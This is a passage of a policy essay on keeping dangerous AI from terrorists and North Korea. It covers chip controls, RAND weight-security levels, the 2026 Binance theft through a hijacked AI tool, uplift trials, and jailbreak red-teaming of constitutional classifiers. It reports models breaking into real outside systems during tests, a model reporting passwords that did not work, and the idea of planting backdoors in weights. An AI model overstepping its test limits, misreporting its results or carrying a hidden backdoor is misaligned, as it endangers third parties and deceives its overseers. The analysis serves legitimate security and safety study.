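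The check would not have found the chips in Russia, because the new owner could keep them offline. A chip that stops responding may also be broken, in storage or behind a faulty connection. If regulators checked a million chips each month and 0.5 per cent failed to respond for innocent reasons, that would be 5,000 chips. Regulators would notice if 8,000 chips disappeared from one buyer, but they probably would not notice if the few dozen that North Korea might want went missing.

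Expiring licences and networking limits would do more against North Korea because they could make smuggled chips useless for a large training run. But North Korea has skilled hackers and could spend months attacking the chips' protections in a laboratory. A method that worked on one chip might work on all chips of that type.

These features would do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because the new owners have no reason to install an update that would expose or disable their hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues expect protection to improve as new generations replace old chips. They acknowledge that firmware features "are not intended to achieve perfect security", would only reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, and cannot completely replace export controls.

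### What they would do against terrorists

A location check would do little to stop a terrorist cell, which could buy four accelerators through a front company in an approved country and use them there. The chips would report exactly the location they were supposed to. Tech Policy Press similarly points out that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way.

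Expiring licences could help if the supplier refused to renew them after police identified the cell, but until then the front company would renew like any other customer. Limits on networking chips together would not hinder the cell, because any practical limit has to let a legitimate small business connect four chips.

Consumer graphics cards are even harder to cover. The bill applies to the chip classes that export rules already restrict, so it might cover new exports of the most powerful gaming cards. It would not cover slower cards or the many cards already in people's homes, and a group that needed only one of those would never have to connect to a landmark server.

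## Protecting model weights from theft

Chip controls do little to stop a terrorist cell that needs only four accelerators. Keeping a dangerous closed model from such a cell therefore depends on protecting the file that contains the model's weights. Once the file is stolen, the company cannot recall it because nobody can tell how many copies exist, as with the Tinners' bomb designs.

A thief also escapes the developer's filters and can train the model further to remove its refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues add that further training can also make the model better at harmful tasks. RAND (2024) put the computing cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about $3 for a thousand pages of answers.

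### RAND's five levels

That estimate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which has become the usual standard for judging weight security. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins, and sorts attackers into five numbered classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each security level should usually stop attackers in the class with the same number.

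| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
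| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

SL3 accounts for insiders because of their access. A senior researcher may have little money and no hacking skill, but may already be able to open files that an outsider would spend months trying to reach. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

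Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. If a company guards its data centre well but leaves an old copy of the weights on a poorly protected test server, a thief can steal that copy instead.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

To reach SL3, the company first reduces the number of copies of the weights and moves them to a few closely monitored, dedicated machines. Most researchers never need to read the weights file, so they use the model through an interface that answers requests but makes copying the weights difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive access. The company also runs a programme to detect insider threats and pays an elite outside team to attempt a theft. It needs two independent layers of security, so that a single flaw or stolen password does not defeat both.

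At SL4 the company must assume that attackers know of many software flaws nobody else has found, so it builds the critical protections into hardware. It isolates the machines that store the weights, bans personal devices near them and physically limits how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. SL4 also requires four independent security layers, occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors.

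Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is effective because the weights of large models are so big. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy the roughly 800 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights in about 11 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. Ordinary answers would still get through, because a server that produces 1,300 tokens a second sends out only about 5 kilobytes of text in that time. But a company with thousands of servers would have to limit each small group of them separately, and the method protects small models poorly. At one megabyte a second, a thief could still copy a specialised 5-gigabyte biology model in under an hour and a half. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and cheap and others thinking they would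 not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

SL5 goes much further. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody works with them unsupervised. The company needs eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to that for top-secret government material. It develops its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop, probably with help from national security agencies.

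### A well-funded terrorist group

Hendrycks asks companies to meet security level 3 or 4 (SL3 or SL4) on RAND's scale, where SL3 is the level meant to stop attackers such as terrorist groups. The scale may overstate these groups' abilities, since few have the ten experienced hackers used to define that level. A group with a million dollars might do better to hire a criminal gang or bribe an employee, but SL3 should protect against both.

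A terrorist group might not have to steal the weights itself. In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who think that everyone should have unrestricted access to AI, or that AI systems should be free of human control. Such an employee might publish a model's weights without wanting to help terrorists, but terrorists could download them the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore consider the public release of weapons-capable weights possibly a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Controls on a company's own staff may thus do more to keep weights from terrorists than defences against the terrorists' hackers.

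But SL3 is probably a minimum, because RAND defined its classes in 2024 by the number of people and dollars an attacker has. If ten people with a few hundred AI agents can do what used to take a hundred people, a group from the SL3 class can carry out an SL4 operation, and the company's defences have to improve to keep the same rating.

### The Binance theft

North Korea is a much stronger attacker. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies responsibility. US authorities had already linked the group to large thefts that raise money for the North Korean government (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

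Binance's own account begins in June, when an engineer on its wallet team clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer and several colleagues did.

In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that the engineer used a work computer and that the malware got past its security software.

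On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the victim from June. Nine days later they logged on to one engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the other, and ran a script that made Binance's system approve transfers. They took about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance received an alert and began to shut things down, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

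### Which level would stop North Korea?

The operation's methods suggest that it belongs near the top of the SL3 class. Ten experienced people could place a false advertisement, pose as a recruiter, write new malware and use stolen credentials within five months. This classification is a guess, because nobody outside the group knows how many people took part or what they spent. But RAND puts leading state-sponsored groups in the SL4 class, and a state can send more people if its first attempt fails.

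A state can also keep trying. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats earlier in 2026. A company with a 98 per cent chance of stopping each attack has only about a 31 per cent chance of stopping 58 in a row.

Some SL3 measures would have made the theft harder. With dedicated machines for sensitive work, an engineer's everyday laptop would not have given access to the valuable files. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action might have helped less, because the attackers controlled two engineers' computers and could have approved their own request unless approval had to come from a separate device. The hijacked AI tool is a newer problem. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had more access than it needed. AI companies rely heavily on AI agents internally, and anyone who hijacks an agent with broad permissions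 gains much the same access as a corrupt employee.

Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, or 45 per cent of the total, but nobody can freeze a copied file, so an AI company has to stop the theft before the copy is complete. The company may have more time to act, though, because a large model's weights take a long time to pass through a low-bandwidth connection, whereas a thief can move a billion dollars with a very short message.

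North Korean hackers have used other routes that an AI company would have to close. In 2025 they stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit by compromising a developer's laptop at one of its suppliers, Fortune (2026) reports. North Koreans have also used AI to pretend to be in another country, got IT jobs at cryptocurrency companies, and then exploited their access, according to Fortune (2025). SL3 addresses both routes by extending security checks to suppliers and monitoring employees.

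SL4 is the sensible target against North Korea, but it offers no guarantee. RAND cites an old estimate from a defector that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. An attack of the kind SL5 is meant to stop might cost up to $1 billion. If North Korea can launder the nearly $3.5 billion from Binance that remains unfrozen, it could pay for several. It may still lack the expertise and decades-old infrastructure that RAND expects of the most capable states. But the choice within "SL3 or SL4" matters, because a company that stops at SL3 has prepared for terrorists but not for North Korea, the pariah state most likely to attack it.

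Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could also deter theft by announcing, truthfully or not, that they had hidden back doors in their weights, so that no thief could trust a stolen model. This might worry a government that wanted to put the model in its military systems, but a terrorist cell that only wanted answers about a pathogen would have much less to fear. A real back door could also endanger the company's own customers if anyone discovered it.

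### What developers have reached

AI companies reveal little about their defences, partly because the details would help attackers, but Anthropic has been among the more open. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, some of which were meant to protect the weights from theft. The standard is Anthropic's own and is not RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Under Anthropic's policy, the standard did not have to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The standard would therefore not have covered a months-long North Korean operation against chosen employees.

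A later version of the policy is stricter about insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends that the whole industry protect weights even from chief executives, with SL4 as the standard. This recommendation does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4, and the company has said that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, citing RAND's view of SL5.

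Outside assessments are scarce and informal. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no laboratory states its level publicly. If the estimate is right, some leading laboratories were not reliably secure against their own employees, let alone North Korea. RAND had said in 2024 that leading companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These recommendations included centralising copies of the weights and cutting the number of people with access.

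The risk of theft also depends more on the least secure company than on the average one. A thief who wants a model that can find software flaws can choose among several developers, so SL4 security at one of them achieves little if a rival with a similar model remains at SL2.

### Leaks so far

By mid-2024, RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model had leaked irretrievably. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 weights from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required hacking, because the developer had let the weights leave its own computers. RAND's advice to keep fewer copies is aimed at this weakness.

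A short list of known leaks is poor evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders often go undetected for years. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and the developer might never find out. Ideological leaks are easier to count because the leaker wants people to have the file.

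### Distillation

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods, although the rival gets only an imitation of the model.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might make. SL3 includes a limit on how much each set of credentials can use the model, but a rival can get around the limit by opening more accounts. So a developer has to look for patterns across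 accounts, such as thousands of customers who ask similar questions or pay in the same way.

Distillation does not replace training from scratch. If those exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 16 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the number DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rival still needs a good model to start from, chips, and engineers, which Chinese AI companies have and terrorist groups mostly lack.

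A terrorist would also have trouble distilling the most dangerous knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen gives no answers to copy, unless its safeguards fail. General skill at reasoning and programming is much easier to copy, and the new model may not refuse the requests that the original refuses. The main danger to nonproliferation is therefore that a capable company distils a closed model and then publishes the weights of its own, which anyone can download. Better security for the original weights would not prevent this.

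### Slower research, vetting and foreign staff

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that interfere with research. Some insisted that weights could never be secure unless the company limited access to at most a few dozen people. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface reduces the interference by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. At SL4 and above, however, RAND expects significant losses of convenience and efficiency, and a company that accepts them may fall behind a less careful competitor. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same security measures of every company.

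Hendrycks and colleagues also want more thorough background checks. They say American companies avoid rigorous checks for fear of breaking discrimination law, and they would change the law so that firms can assess security risks before giving people access. They would also have the government share information about people whom AI companies had dismissed as serious security risks, which could stop a dangerous employee from moving to another laboratory. This could also work as a secret blacklist, so anyone on it should at least be able to see the accusation and challenge it.

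Foreign researchers have the most to lose from stricter vetting, although the 2025 paper opposes removing Chinese nationals en masse. Nationality is a poor guide to the insiders SL3 should stop, since an angry employee or someone who wants to set AI free could come from any country. North Korean IT workers get hired by lying about who and where they are, so meeting candidates in person and checking their documents would do more to stop them than suspecting foreigners in general. If only 30 people can reach the weights, the company can vet them closely and leave thousands of others alone.

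Research ideas are much harder to contain than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found that ideas can leak through conversations, conference talks or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting them at the highest security levels could require shielded buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. But a company can set different levels for each, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas.

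That division suits the aims of the 2025 paper, even though its information security lever covers both. A better training method is of little use to a terrorist cell that will never train a large model, but it is more useful to a pariah state. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing two years of advances could let North Korea do with 1,000 chips what would otherwise take 8,000.

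## How much AI models help non-experts build weapons or attack infrastructure

Keeping a model's weights from terrorists is worthwhile only if the model would let them do something they could not otherwise do. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would, because they expect AI to guide people without specialist training through designing a pathogen or breaking into the systems that run a power grid, which today takes experts or a government.

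Researchers test whether AI models help non-experts cause such harm by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine. In biology, they have found large gains on written tasks but small, uncertain gains in laboratory work. Novice hackers also gained little in a recent trial, though some models can now break into real systems by themselves.

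### Knowledge tests

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent overall and outscored 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their specialities.

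The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate has to pick out all the true ones. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time would get a seven-statement question completely right only about 21 per cent of the time.

Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by guesswork and other shortcuts, but it scored lower than earlier models on two other biology tests. For the 61 per cent result, SecureBio used a version of the model without OpenAI's biological filters and left out questions the model refused. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge, which may be much more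 than an ordinary customer could get from it.

Other tests have models carry out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had eight models use biology software and write instructions for laboratory robots, then compared the results with 175 hours of work by human experts. The models matched or beat the experts, and the study checked one of the tasks in a laboratory.

### Trials on paper

Testing a model alone does not show what a beginner could do with it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials, both from 2024, of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. One had 15 teams and the other had 30 experts, and neither found that AI helped significantly. By 2025, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people without it.

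Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions from eight biology tests. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Ten people without a scientific background answered the shorter questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, usually did one longer computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

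AI multiplied the novices' accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe them as "4.16 times more accurate" with AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

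The group without AI did slightly better on only one of the eight tests, a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. So some of AI's advantage on the other tests may have come from finding the right source. Novices with AI also often scored lower than the models did on their own, which means they were not using the models to their full ability. The written results come from only ten people, all of whom knew when they had AI. Scale AI, the company Wang used to run, carried out the trial with SecureBio.

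Some developers' own trials provide less evidence about uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and a comparison of two AI models cannot show how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

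The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in a laboratory whether novices' plans for recreating a virus were feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those with only the internet.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Carrying out a good plan is much harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on work of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked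 with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In growing human cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and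 estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main result because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to finish with AI and 12 per cent without. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Results also tended to favour the AI group in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), but it had only ten participants.

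### Why high scores did not lead to success

Experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter or recognise a bad answer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

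The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way of joining them before starting lab work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were recorded as requesting the right pieces but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21.

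Even 41 per cent may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful in their hands-on work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would probably show more uplift, though transcripts alone can't show how much.

Newer models still struggle with practical detail. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether a model can adapt published procedures as scientists have had to do in practice. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent on the benchmark's 149 tasks, and the other eight models scored between 34 and 47 per cent. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that existing tests may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting results of everyday experiments.

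### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group that AI could have made more dangerous. The Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the cult had limited expertise, and that similar groups with AI could do far worse, above all with pathogens.

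Aum Shinrikyo was well equipped, with trained chemists, a biologist with graduate training, plenty of money, its own laboratories, and front companies that could buy supplies. Its chemical weapons killed people, but its factory for making sarin in bulk never worked properly. The cult made the sarin used in Tokyo in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Its biological weapons failed: it tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and nobody is known to have died. The anthrax that scientists later analysed was a harmless vaccine strain.

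| | What Aum had | What it lacked | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Graduates in chemistry and biology | Experience with the pathogens it chose | A great deal |
| Skill | Years to practise | Reliable production and release | Advice when something fails, but no practice |
| Material | Money, buildings and front companies | A dangerous strain, as far as anyone has shown | Little directly |
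| Organisation | Loyal members and secrecy | Patience and honest criticism of its leader's plans | Fewer specialists to recruit |

A model would have helped Aum's biologists most by explaining why an experiment had failed, as a more experienced colleague could. It might also have helped them discover that their anthrax was harmless, if they did not already know, but they would still have needed to get a dangerous strain. A leader who demands quick results and punishes doubters may also ignore warnings from a model as readily as warnings from a scientist.

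Aum's scientists were also unlike the beginners in the trials. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come sooner, and that future trials should study realistic attackers. This seems right, because a trained biologist can ask better questions and spot more bad answers. A trial showing no uplift for undergraduates is therefore only modestly reassuring about a group like Aum.

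### Are materials and hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the sceptics' case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that AI may lower some information barriers, but an attacker still has to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how. Governments can make each of those steps harder by screening synthetic DNA orders more thoroughly and tracking access to dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach to restrictions on models because screening and tracking would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

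The laboratory trial partly supports them. Most participants failed even though Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials. A real group would also have to find its own supplies, set up a laboratory, connect the separate stages and handle something dangerous.

But a group needs only one member to succeed. If ten people each had the same 6.6 per cent chance as the participants without AI, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would complete the core tasks would be about 49 per cent. A low average success rate therefore protects less than it seems to, at least for the part of the work that the trial covered.

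Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the sceptics treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes or keeping samples sterile, in weeks without a teacher, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, which they accept is a real barrier. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which a very large number of people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone.

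Over half of the novices grew cells without AI, even though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues. Their claim about the simplest route is harder to judge, because publishing a full demonstration would help attackers.

Both sides agree that expert judgement is scarce, and models may matter most by supplying it. The VCT tests troubleshooting, a skill that takes people years to learn. If beginners can successfully act on a model's answers, the strongest part of the barrier weakens. The 2025 trial suggests that they often could not at that time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, although the user must still do the work.

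AI could also weaken the controls on materials. SecureBio tests whether a model can get a dangerous order past the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent. An order that passes the software might still fail, because suppliers can also check who their customers are. But the result means that the better screening Kapoor and Narayanan want will have to withstand attackers who have AI.

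Forecasters expect the overall danger to rise by a smaller factor than the uplift, even if the uplift is large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate depends on many unknowns, but it implies that the respondents, too, saw motives and materials as limits. Doubling the likelihood would still be serious if the outbreak could kill millions.

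### Hacking

AI might help beginners more with hacking than with laboratory work, since hacking requires only a computer. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, half of them with AI.

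Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The novices gained most on the opening steps, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started and stay motivated. The models refused some requests from half of the people with AI, so the same models without safeguards might have helped more.

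These results are already dated, since the participants used models such as o3 and GPT-5. The trial also measured how well a person hacks with an AI assistant, whereas newer models can do much of the hacking themselves. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

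These incidents are better evidence of ability than exercise scores because the victims were real organisations, but they don't show that a model could black out a city. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the most sophisticated infrastructure attacks to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type, which a terrorist cell could not do. Shutting down a small, badly defended water company would take much less preparation.

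Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have coped with automation before. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the early years of internet worms were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

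### Attacks and plots that used AI

Criminals and governments already use AI to hack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work. In the Binance theft of October 2026, North Korean hackers hijacked an AI tool that belonged to the victim.

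The Chinese and North Korean groups could already hack, so AI mainly saved them labour or gave them another way to gain access. The ransom case is closer to the threat described in the 2025 paper, because one person with a model did work that would normally take a team.

AI has made less difference in physical attacks so far. Police say the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and American prosecutors say the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May had also consulted a chatbot. Both used conventional explosives, which bombers were making long before chatbots existed, and each killed only himself.

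The known biological cases involve people with training. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the conversations. The same experiments can serve medicine or a weapon, so a company that sees only a scientist's questions may be unable to tell which one the scientist intends.

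## Safeguards on closed frontier models

A terrorist who cannot steal a model's weights can still open an account and ask the model for help. The developers that invest most in safeguards can probably keep an inexperienced person from getting much help with a weapon. A skilled and patient group is harder to stop. By December 2025, British government experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, and widely known tricks worked on some developers' models.

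Hendrycks and colleagues want several layers of protection because each will sometimes fail. They compare safeguards to equipment in some chemical plants that automatically neutralises a hazardous chemical if someone extracts it without permission. A commercial AI model can have up to five layers: its own refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring that leads to bans, identity checks, and limits on who may use the model.

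### Refusals

Developers train a model during post-training to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, by rewarding it when it declines. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, so an unusual way of asking, called a jailbreak, may still bring it out. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, so whoever has one effectively has a model without safeguards.

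Refusals have improved. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But even with a 91.5 per cent refusal rate, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds.

Getting a model to answer one harmful question may not help an amateur much. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many different questions. The answers also have to be reliable, because a non-expert can't tell a good one from a bad one. The researchers therefore concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

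### Classifiers

Their defence adds classifiers, which are separate AI models that judge whether a text is dangerous. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of both kinds, including translated and disguised ones. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

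Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have done it, but a fault in the software around the classifier was responsible.

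The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. A more practical version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts not used in its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. This version increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a weakness in this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so attackers could disguise material in ways that neither detected. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

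In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity while it writes. The protected model has already done nearly all the necessary computation, so the probe adds almost none. On a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

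| System | Attempts in the test | Serious jailbreaks found | Of these, universal | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

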